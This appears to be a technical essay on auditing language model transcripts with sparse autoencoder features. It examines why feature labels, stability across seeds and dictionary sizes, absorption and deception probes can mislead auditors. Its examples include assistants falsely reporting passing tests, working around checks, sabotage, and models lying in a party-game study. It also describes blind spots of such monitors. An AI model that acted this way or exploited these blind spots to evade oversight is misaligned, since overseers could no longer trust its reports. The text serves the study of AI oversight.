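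These averages probably overstate sensitivity for the features auditors care about most. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from two million tokens, or that often stopped firing when they cut its examples to about 20 tokens. This removed 79% of features in the largest dictionaries. A feature for covert sabotage could easily meet both criteria for exclusion. This measure of sensitivity is also relative to the feature's own examples, so a "deception" feature that doesn't fire on misleading omissions could still score 1.0.

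### Random networks

A label score needs a baseline, since a method that gives high scores to meaningless features would be no use. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' trained weights with random numbers. They then followed the usual procedure, using a Llama model to write and score labels for 100 features from each SAE.

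For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the random versions overlapped with those of the trained version. In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with new noise every time the token appeared, so that repeated tokens no longer shared a vector, and scores fell almost to chance.

That control suggests that the random networks were preserving information about which word they received. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, which is enough for an SAE to find a feature for "Thursday" and for a language model to label it correctly. Heap and colleagues found support for this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

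A "Thursday" feature from a random network can be accurately labelled and work well for someone who only wants to tag text. The result is more damaging to claims about what a model has learned or represents, such as Anthropic's reading of the "guilt and shame" feature in the episode of the emptied files. A high label score can't support that reading, because random networks, which have learned nothing, get high scores too. The result also weakens any inference from a dictionary's average score. If simple word features can produce a high average, that average is weak evidence that a label like "strategic manipulation" is accurate, so an auditor should report the scores of the particular features used in the audit.

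The overlap between trained and random models isn't universal. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in their smaller models, and cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues in which label scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more.

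### Random features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their "soft-frozen" version, each feature's direction in the decoder (W_dec) started at random and had to stay close to that starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In another version, the encoder's weights (W_enc) were random and fixed, and training adjusted only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

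GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE and predicted which of 100 texts activated each one. For one popular design, the average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper's abstract gives 0.87). Features in the constrained SAEs also had sensible labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The scores come from single runs, and Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports more noise in standard SAE metrics than researchers had assumed, so the gap of 0.02 is weak evidence of a difference.

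The soft-frozen SAE's result doesn't show that random features are as easy to label as trained ones. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a learned component three-quarters as long as the random one, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. More importantly, the SAE's encoder was trained, and the encoder determines which texts activate a feature, which are the texts that labels describe. The SAE with the random encoder is therefore a fairer control for labels, and it did far worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Evidently, the score depends much more on learning when a feature should activate than on learning its exact direction.

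Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", but their tests on artificial data give a more direct reason for concern. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text, so the percentages may not transfer. If the pattern does transfer, rare behaviours are the least likely to have a feature of their own, and any feature that fires on them will have a label written for something else.

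One test that Paulo and colleagues introduced does separate trained SAEs from random ones. They amplify a feature while the model writes, then test whether the resulting text makes the label easier to guess. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than random features, especially when the amplification was strong. An auditor with a separate reader model can also run the test, but it would show only what the feature does in the reader model.

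### Features that may have no good label

Some features in the same experiments are hard to describe by the texts that activate them. One makes the model produce words about reputation. It activates wherever such a word is likely to come next, in contexts with no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. If it were used to tag finished transcripts, the tags would look erratic, although the feature's effect on the model is easy to explain.

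Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that researchers shouldn't assume every feature has a meaning that words can capture. They looked at which output tokens each feature makes more likely, and counted a feature as semantic if those tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and the effect was concentrated on a few of them. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B passed, and 26% in the 9B version. The rest may still have meaning, because Liu and Deng set their cut-offs at the median values for one layer, which partly fixes the pass rate in advance, and because a feature for sarcasm could fail just because sarcasm has no vocabulary of its own. But a labelling model that must label every feature will also label those with no simple meaning, and these labels will look the same as the others.

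### Putting labels to people

Ying and colleagues designed two sets of crowdsourced tasks for checking topic models. One set, which extends word intrusion, tests whether a topic is coherent. The other tests whether the researcher's label matches the topic. Testing these separately is useful because a coherent topic can still have the wrong label. For example, one of their topics might concern either healthcare or reproductive rights. They recommend using the tasks to supplement careful reading and custom tests.

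*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes a version of the coherence task called intruder detection, in which a judge sees several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't without seeing a label. For an audit, the intruder should come from the same kind of transcript as the other texts, because a judge could easily pick out a cookery blog among four coding sessions, whatever the feature responds to.

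For the label task, a person could read an excerpt in which the feature is active and choose between the feature's label and three others. The task is harder when the alternatives are close in meaning to the label. People will easily pick "works around a check" over "apologises" and "asks the user a question", but they will pick it over "discusses a failing test" and "asks permission to skip a step" only if it is the best description. The excerpts should include some in which the feature is only weakly active. Some items should also reverse the task by showing the person the label and two excerpts found by keyword search, one in which the feature is active and one in which it is inactive, and asking which fits the label better. If people often pick the inactive one, the label describes something the feature doesn't track.

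An auditor can't check a whole dictionary this way, but doesn't need to. Checking 200 labels, with 20 excerpts each and three people per excerpt, takes 12,000 judgements, or about 100 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Finding the right people is harder. Crowdworkers may not know what an ordinary debugging session looks like, in which case their disagreement with a label would be weak evidence against it.

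### Rewriting labels for the audited transcripts

Labels usually come from general text, but a feature may fire for other reasons in the transcripts under study. Paulo and colleagues found that using another dataset instead of the SAE's own training data made little difference to scores. This offers some reassurance about labels on average, but an audit's transcripts can be far more specialised. For example, the personification finding by Jiang and colleagues depended on a new label.

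Relabelling features can make an audit less objective. Eshima, Imai and Sasaki (2020) raise this problem for topic models in *Keyword Assisted Topic Models*. They argue that naming topics after fitting a model can compromise objectivity, because researchers decide what a topic means after seeing the results. In their method, researchers choose a few keywords for each concept beforehand and the model builds topics around them. The resulting topics were easier to interpret than LDA's and matched human coding better. An auditor with a ready-made dictionary can't do quite the same, but can write down what a label should cover before seeing how often the feature fires in each model.

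If the auditor relabels a feature, they can draw examples from one half of the transcripts and test the new label on the other half. They should test it on each model separately, because a label may fit one and not the other. For example, a feature labelled "Skips a check" might fire on skipped checks in the new version's transcripts, but mostly on users asking to skip the explanation in the old version's. The difference in counts would then compare two different behaviours.

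### Trying to break a label

Anyone with the reader model and its SAE can easily look for counterexamples by running the feature on any text. Bills and colleagues did this with neurons. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, ran the neuron on them and revised the explanation based on the results, which raised the scores.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on texts that closely resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. The usual tests are easier because they use random texts for comparison. They find that automatic labels tend to be too broad and that the closer comparison exposes biases in existing methods. They also write labels with separate components, so that two unrelated triggers can be described separately instead of in one vague phrase, and refine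 the labels over several rounds. For the label "works around a check", the similar texts that don't activate the feature would include a session in which the assistant reports a failing test and leaves it alone, and one in which it explains why skipping tests is a bad idea.

A language model can also write texts designed to separate a behaviour from its usual wording. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine such texts with token injection, which inserts chosen tokens into a text to test whether those tokens alone activate a supposed "reasoning" feature. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a sparsity penalty can favour stable cues that accompany a behaviour over the behaviour itself, which varies much more between texts.

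## Would a second dictionary or a different setting give the same answer?

A frozen dictionary gives repeatable scores, but a different dictionary might not lead to the same finding. SAE training starts from random values, as topic model training usually does. The dictionary's size, its training data, the layer and the aggregation rule are also choices, and a finding that depends on one of them may disappear when another auditor chooses differently.

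### Training again from another starting point

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the random starting values. Feature 412 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 412 in another, so they paired the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

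They matched the features twice, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matches, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Later papers often quote the 30% alone, but it comes from the largest model tested. In the tests on Pythia, the overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

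In a comparison of nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label had a detection score of 0.87, but the feature it was paired with in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. This is a serious problem for claims that a behaviour is absent because an auditor found no feature for it, since another seed might have produced one.

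Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear:

p̂_i = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

The average was about 0.75. Roughly half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. More training improved stability up to a point, but about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

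A stability estimate for each feature is more useful to an auditor than an average for the dictionary, because an audit may rely on only a few features. It can also reveal a problem that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but many labels still scored well, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models.

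### A score for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose reporting one number for how well two dictionaries agree. For dictionaries A and A′ with n features each, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) max_π Σ_i |cos(a_i, a′_π(i))|

Here a_i is the decoder direction of feature i, and π is a one-to-one pairing of the features. The score is the average similarity under the best pairing, so 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. The score can be high even when many features match poorly. For example, it would be 0.80 if 60% of the features matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5.

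Song and colleagues reached about 0.80 on Pythia 160M with TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest activations. They chose each design's settings to maximise this score, so 0.80 is close to a best case for their setup. Common features were much more consistent than rare ones:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
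| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This is a problem for auditors looking for rare misconduct. More similar pairs of directions also tended to have more similar labels. A language model rated the labels of the most similar pairs 8.3 out of 10 for closeness in meaning, and those of the least similar pairs 1.7.

Low consistency doesn't prove that the features are wrong. In a test on artificial data with 80 true features, dictionaries of 160 features matched the true ones well (0.95) but agreed less with each other (0.77). Because the dictionaries had more features than they needed, each run could represent the same true features slightly differently.

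The studies' results differ on which designs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than the standard design with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One possible reason is that many features in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs hardly ever fired, which lowered their average consistency. An auditor would do better to measure the consistency of the dictionary in use than to infer it from the design.

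Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but want evidence of consistency before anyone uses them to verify a model's safety. This distinction seems right. For example, the finding that Grok-4 tends to clarify ambiguities doesn't depend on the Llama dictionary being reproducible, because an LLM judge counted how often it occurred. Using another dictionary might not have revealed the habit, but it couldn't have changed the judge's count for the same hypothesis.

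### How dictionary size changes the answer

A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three features in a larger dictionary. One fired on letters, one on digits and one on encoded text.

Splitting can change what an auditor reports. Suppose that a small dictionary has one feature for hedging, a larger one has three narrower features in its place, and no response contains more than one kind of hedge. The numbers are invented:

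| Dictionary | Feature | Old version | New version | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Hedging | 22% | 30% | +8 |
| Large | Admits being unsure of a fact | 12% | 6% | −6 |
| Large | Recommends asking a professional | 4% | 18% | +14 |
| Large | Answers that "it depends" | 6% | 6% | 0 |

The auditor reports that hedging has increased when using the small dictionary, but with the large one, a labelling model could easily call the first of the three features "hedging", and the auditor would report that hedging had halved. Combining the three features restores the original figures, but only if the auditor finds them all. Splitting can also hide a change. If the eight-point rise were spread evenly over four narrower features, each would rise by only two points, and an auditor who looked only at the 200 features with the largest gaps, as Jiang and colleagues did, might miss all four.

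Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no single dictionary size is correct. A canonical set of features would be unique, complete and atomic (no feature could be broken down further). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

One way to test a dictionary's completeness is to add features from a larger dictionary and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the smaller dictionary was missing something. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. The smaller dictionary's reconstructions were also considerably worse on texts where that feature fired.

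Researchers tested whether features could be broken down further by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE expressed each direction as a sum of about four more basic ones on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from exact.

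The sparsity penalty helps explain why large dictionaries combine concepts. Six features can describe three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then needs two active features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so only one needs to be active at a time. Similarly, a large dictionary might have a feature for "apologetic refusals of medical questions" but no general feature for refusals. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

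More recent evidence suggests that dictionary size matters less for common features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

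According to their theory, dictionaries recover the most common features in their training data first and add rarer ones as they grow, if the sparsity setting is suitable. That is encouraging for an auditor measuring a common behaviour, such as apologising, but much less so for one looking for a rare behaviour, such as sabotage. Their SAEs worked on embeddings of whole texts, so the result may not apply to the token-level dictionaries that most auditors use.

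A larger dictionary will not necessarily find more rare features either. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider concepts that vary continuously, like positions on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its training loss by covering such a concept with ever narrower features. In one simulation, a dictionary with room for 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones because most of its capacity went to a single common concept. They leave open whether this happens in real models, and some of their artificial concepts did not cause the problem.

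### When a benchmark score is steady but misleading

Developers usually compare dictionaries by their benchmark scores, but dictionaries with similar scores can have different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The smaller runs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. But for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. This suggests that the runs started from the same random values, which may have raised these percentages.

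In May 2026, Chanin audited the benchmarks themselves, using six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection. The audit had three parts.

First, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one fixed SAE, so any difference between runs came from the benchmark. Second, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to calculate how well each SAE had recovered those features. A good score should be higher for better SAEs. The table gives the spread over the five runs (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) and the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. For scores that use a chosen number of features, that number is in brackets.

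| Score | What it tests | Spread | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features can identify a known concept | 0.3% (5) | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.2% (5) | no separate test |
| Automated interpretation | Whether labels predict where features fire | 0.5% | no test possible |
| RAVEL | Whether features can change one fact about something and leave others alone | 0.2% | no test possible |
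| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting features stops a classifier relying on a misleading cue | 4.4% (10) | 0.65 (10), −0.64 (500) |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting features harms one classifier but not related ones | 39% (10) | −0.03 (10), 0.60 (500) |

The scores of two SAEs with one run each must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation over the five runs to be significantly different at the 95% level. That threshold is 0.016 for automated interpretation and about 0.04 for TPP with ten features, which is more than the average TPP score of 0.025. SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at its usual setting of ten features.

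In the third part, Chanin followed four quite different SAEs through training, during which a good score should generally rise. With 500 features, both SCR and TPP fell. With ten features, SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin then compared four similar variants of one design, training each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed.

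Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP at all, and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six. Ghosh and colleagues also used SCR and TPP, so this weakens some of their evidence that small training runs are good enough. It doesn't affect their results on reconstruction or matching features.

A score can pass the first part of the audit and still miss serious damage. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each feature still fired on the same texts but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The automated interpretation score stayed at 0.79 and both probing scores barely changed, because all three depend only on when features fire. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. SCR and TPP, the two least reliable scores, did detect the fault, dropping to about zero.

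The damage matters for some claims but not others. An auditor who only tags transcripts would get exactly the same tags from the shuffled SAE, but one who amplifies a "deception" feature to see how the model's behaviour changes would be amplifying something else.

A score can also be steady because it is near its maximum. Sparse probing, when allowed 16 features, was more than 99% accurate at detecting single known features for almost every artificial SAE, although the SAEs' match with the truth ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin's second and third parts used only one real language model and mainly one artificial dataset, so other setups might rank the scores differently. None of the six examines whether a second training run would produce the same features.

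### Repeating a finding

An auditor can test this by repeating the whole analysis with a second dictionary or a different setting. The auditor should first state the finding in terms of behaviour, such as "the new version works around checks more often", because "feature 2 fires more often" has no meaning in another dictionary.

The auditor then looks for corresponding features in each new dictionary. Comparing directions works for two seeds at the same layer, but it isn't reliable across layers and is impossible between reader models whose activation vectors differ in length. A more general method is to run both dictionaries on a reference collection and match features that fire on the same texts. This collection must be separate from the audited transcripts, because features matched on those transcripts will almost inevitably show the same trend. Activations also differ in scale between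 dictionaries, so the auditor needs to reset each threshold, for example to the same percentile of activations on the reference collection.

Suppose that the original analysis found a rise from 5% to 12% of sessions, and that the repeats gave these invented results:

| Change to the analysis | Corresponding feature | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | original feature | 7 |
| Second seed | one | 6 |
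| Third seed | none | no result |
| Larger dictionary, one narrow feature | one of three | 1 |
| Larger dictionary, any of the three | all three | 6 |
| Earlier layer | one | 3 |
| Mean activation instead of maximum | original feature | −1 |

The third seed doesn't contradict the finding, because its dictionary had no feature that could test it. The auditor should still report that seed, since omitting such cases would make the finding look more robust than it is. The larger dictionary supports the finding once its three narrow features are combined. The last row is the most worrying, because the rise in the maximum may only reflect longer transcripts. The auditor should compare sessions of similar length before reporting a rise.

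Three seeds, two sizes and two layers would require 12 dictionaries, and applying three aggregation rules to each would give 36 results with little extra computation. These results wouldn't be independent, because they would all use the same transcripts. Agreement among them would make it unlikely that the original difference was an artifact of one dictionary, but only new transcripts can show whether it arose by chance.

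Many auditors can't afford to train 12 dictionaries and will use public ones instead. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers many layers and sizes, but Paulo and Belrose learned from the company's researchers that all the SAEs in the collection started from the same seed. An auditor can use it to test whether a finding holds across layers and sizes, but not across seeds.

### Are groups of features more stable?

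One reply is that individual features may change while the group they belong to stays the same. Similarly, a map can give positions using north and east or northeast and northwest, and both pairs of axes describe the same plane.

Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable features rarely reappeared individually but, as a set, covered much the same region of activation space in every run. They showed how this can happen with an artificial dataset built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one shared plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs had largely recovered the plane.

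This makes it plausible that conclusions about groups of features are stable, but it doesn't establish that for the groups that interest auditors. The unstable features covered a large region, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions. Finding that region again doesn't show that a particular group, such as features related to manipulation, would flag the same transcripts. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details like word fragments and punctuation, and deleting them did little harm to the reconstruction. Instability may therefore affect audits of broad themes less than the raw percentages suggest.

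Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. An auditor could use such a dictionary for common behaviours. But unstable features fire less often on average, so selecting for stability may remove some of the features for rare behaviours.

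Grouping features by theme, as Yan and colleagues did in their Diplomacy study, is easier, but the size of the group can distort the result. Suppose an auditor flags a transcript if any feature in a "deception" group fires, and each feature wrongly flags 1% of transcripts independently of the others. A group of 10 features would wrongly flag about 10% of transcripts, and a group of 30 from a larger dictionary about 26%. For a fair comparison, the auditor could combine each group's activations into one score and set the thresholds so that both groups flag the same share of a reference collection. The auditor should also choose the groups before comparing the model versions, because thousands of labels make it easy to find a grouping that gives the same answer with both dictionaries.

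## Does the feature track the behaviour, or only words that go with it?

A "deception" feature can have a sensible label, reappear in every dictionary an auditor trains, and still be a poor measure of how often a model deceives people. It could easily fire in all four of these sessions:

- The assistant says that every test passed, although two failed.
- The assistant summarises a newspaper report of a fraud trial.
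- The assistant writes a scene in which a spy lies to a border guard.
- The assistant refuses to write a phishing email because it would trick people.

Deception comes up in all four sessions, but the assistant deceives its user only in the first. An auditor who counted flags would report four cases instead of one. Testing the label wouldn't reveal the problem, because "deception" fairly describes what the four texts have in common.

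### Mentioning a behaviour and engaging in it

Many features do not distinguish between a behaviour and discussion of it. Templeton and colleagues report that theirs respond both to concrete instances of a concept and to abstract discussion of it. This helps when testing whether a model has a general concept of deception, but it makes the feature less useful for counting deceptions. Anthropic's pipeline for Mythos Preview removed clusters in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about a concept, but a simple count of how often a feature fires does not filter out such cases.

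Yan and colleagues counted only the assistant's own tokens, which excludes a phishing email that a user pastes in. The feature may still be active while the assistant replies to that email, because activations carry information forward from earlier text. The method also doesn't exclude the fraud summary, the spy scene or the refusal, since the assistant wrote all three.

Even detectors trained specifically on deception have this problem. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes that other researchers had trained to separate honest from deceptive text. All the test cases were ones that Gupta, Nutter and colleagues considered honest, such as sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers that the user had requested, and translations of a deceptive line. The probes often flagged a large share of them as deceptive. An SAE feature,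 which isn't trained to make this distinction, has no obvious reason to do better.

A search test by Jiang and colleagues is more encouraging. They searched for texts matching the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", first with ordinary embeddings and then with SAE features whose labels resembled the query. The embeddings returned a text about loops, containing the line "The context memory is getting corrupted". The features returned a text that was itself stuck in a loop, repeating the French phrase "de la peur et". So a feature can respond to a behaviour rather than to text that describes it. But Jiang and colleagues took this example from cases where the SAE had done better, and repetition is easy to recognise because it is fully visible in the text. A lie such as "every test passed" is harder to recognise, because the evidence is in a test log that may be thousands of tokens away.

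A lie may also contain no words associated with lying. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave models an invented transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads the Fascist team and the other players demand to know its side. All 38 models lied at least once. When DeLeeuw and colleagues looked at features from the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Of the features they expected to fire, only "secrecy in interactions" did so reliably. The evidence is preliminary because they ran as few as two trials on some models, and bluffing in a game counts as deception only on a broad definition.

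Their other experiment had the opposite result, but it is harder to interpret. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, and SAE activations clearly separated the cases where it traded from those where it refused. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the features capture ethical decision-making. But the features that differed most had labels like "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", and a response that places an order will contain the language of orders whether or not the trade is legal. Testing the features on lawful trades would have shown whether they responded to the misconduct or just to trading.

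SAE features can still contain useful information about deception. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors that used Gemma 2 27B's SAE features did about as well as detectors that used its raw activations, or slightly worse, on most datasets. But the SAE detectors could combine many features and learn from known lies, while an auditor who relies on one feature because it is labelled "deception" can do neither.

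### How absorption causes systematic misses

Some misses come from the way SAEs are trained. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show this with spelling, where it is easy to check whether a feature should have fired. Their main example is the word "short":

1. Every time the word "short" appears, the concept "starts with S" applies as well.
2. An ideal dictionary has one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short", and both fire on the word.
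3. Training can save an activation by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature, which then rebuilds the whole vector alone.
4. The "starts with S" feature now has to stay off for "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include that direction twice. The encoder learns this exception.

The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature combines two directions that are active together. Let s and w be the directions for "starts with S" and "short", each of length 1 and at right angles, and let the activation vector be x = s + w. The penalty is λ times the sum of the feature activations. Two separate features each have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. One combined feature in the direction (s + w)/√2 has an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct x perfectly, so training favours the combined feature.

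Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. When four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then made one concept, present in 5% of cases, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept no longer activated when the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases where its concept occurred.

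Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S fairly well (its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.81 out of 1). But it didn't fire on "short", and a feature for that word fired instead. The "starts with S" component in the "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature's activation was about five times as strong. Turning off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but it had little effect when they removed the "starts with S" component beforehand.

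Absorption occurred in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measured rates are probably too low, because they include only cases where the main feature did not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominated.

An auditor might have a general "deception" feature and a specific one for fake invoices. If the specific feature absorbs the general one, the "deception" feature won't activate on fake invoices. Collecting more transcripts won't help, because the feature will miss the same kind of case each time. Absorption can also distort trends. If a new version of the model tells fewer vague lies but fakes more invoices, the "deception" feature will activate less often, making the model look more honest.

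Absorption is also harder to spot than ordinary feature splitting, where the labels usually show which features belong together. The label "short", for example, doesn't indicate that the feature carries information about the letter S. The auditor therefore needs transcripts known to contain the behaviour, including several specific forms of it, and should check which other features fire when the expected one doesn't.

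### Two behaviours, two methods

An auditor learns more from a feature's agreement with human coding by also measuring a second behaviour, which is the idea behind Campbell and Fiske's comparison of several traits by several methods. In the invented example below, people who have not seen any feature scores code 400 transcripts for two behaviours, concealing a failure and working around a check. The auditor then correlates their codes with the scores of features from two dictionaries.

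| Measures compared | What they share | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment feature, human coding of concealment | Behaviour | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Workaround feature, human coding of workarounds | Behaviour | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Concealment feature, workaround feature | Method | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Human coding of concealment, human coding of workarounds | Method | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Concealment feature, human coding of workarounds | Neither | 0.15 | 0.41 |
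| Workaround feature, human coding of concealment | Neither | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Dictionary A passes. Each feature agrees much better with the human coding of the behaviour it is meant to track than with that of the other behaviour. The two features are only slightly more correlated with each other than the two sets of human codes are.

Dictionary B fails, although its first two correlations might look acceptable in a report. Its concealment feature predicts workarounds (0.41) almost as well as concealment (0.45). With 400 transcripts, each figure is uncertain by about ±0.08, so the difference means little. The two features also correlate with each other at 0.80, whereas people found only a weak connection between the behaviours. Both features probably track something else, such as whether anything went wrong in the session. They may still help the auditor choose transcripts to read, but the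 auditor shouldn't use them to report separate trends for concealment and workarounds.

The human codes are needed for comparison because some behaviours do occur together. If an assistant nearly always hid its workarounds, the human codes for the two behaviours would also be strongly correlated, and a correlation of 0.80 between the features wouldn't be suspicious. The auditor would then need to find or create transcripts with one behaviour but not the other.

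A problem like dictionary B's appears in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which compared probes for different kinds of deception. The scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Control probes formed a separate cluster, which suggests that the deception probes had something meaningful in common. But with correlations this high, an auditor could hardly use the probes to claim that white lies had increased while forgery had not.

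### Known groups that differ in only one way

A known-groups test is easy to pass for the wrong reason if the transcripts with the behaviour also differ from the others in some other way. Suppose a "works around a check" feature fires at these invented rates:

| | Words like "skip" or "bypass" present | Words absent |
|---|---|---|
| Workaround | 90% | 20% |
| No workaround | 70% | 2% |

In the full table, the words raise the rate by about 70 percentage points, whether or not there is a workaround, and the behaviour itself adds only about 20. A typical test would compare only obvious workarounds with ordinary sessions, and its result of 90% against 2% would look excellent, but separating the two effects requires the two mixed groups.

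von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used this approach to test eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same character prompt, many of the probes failed.

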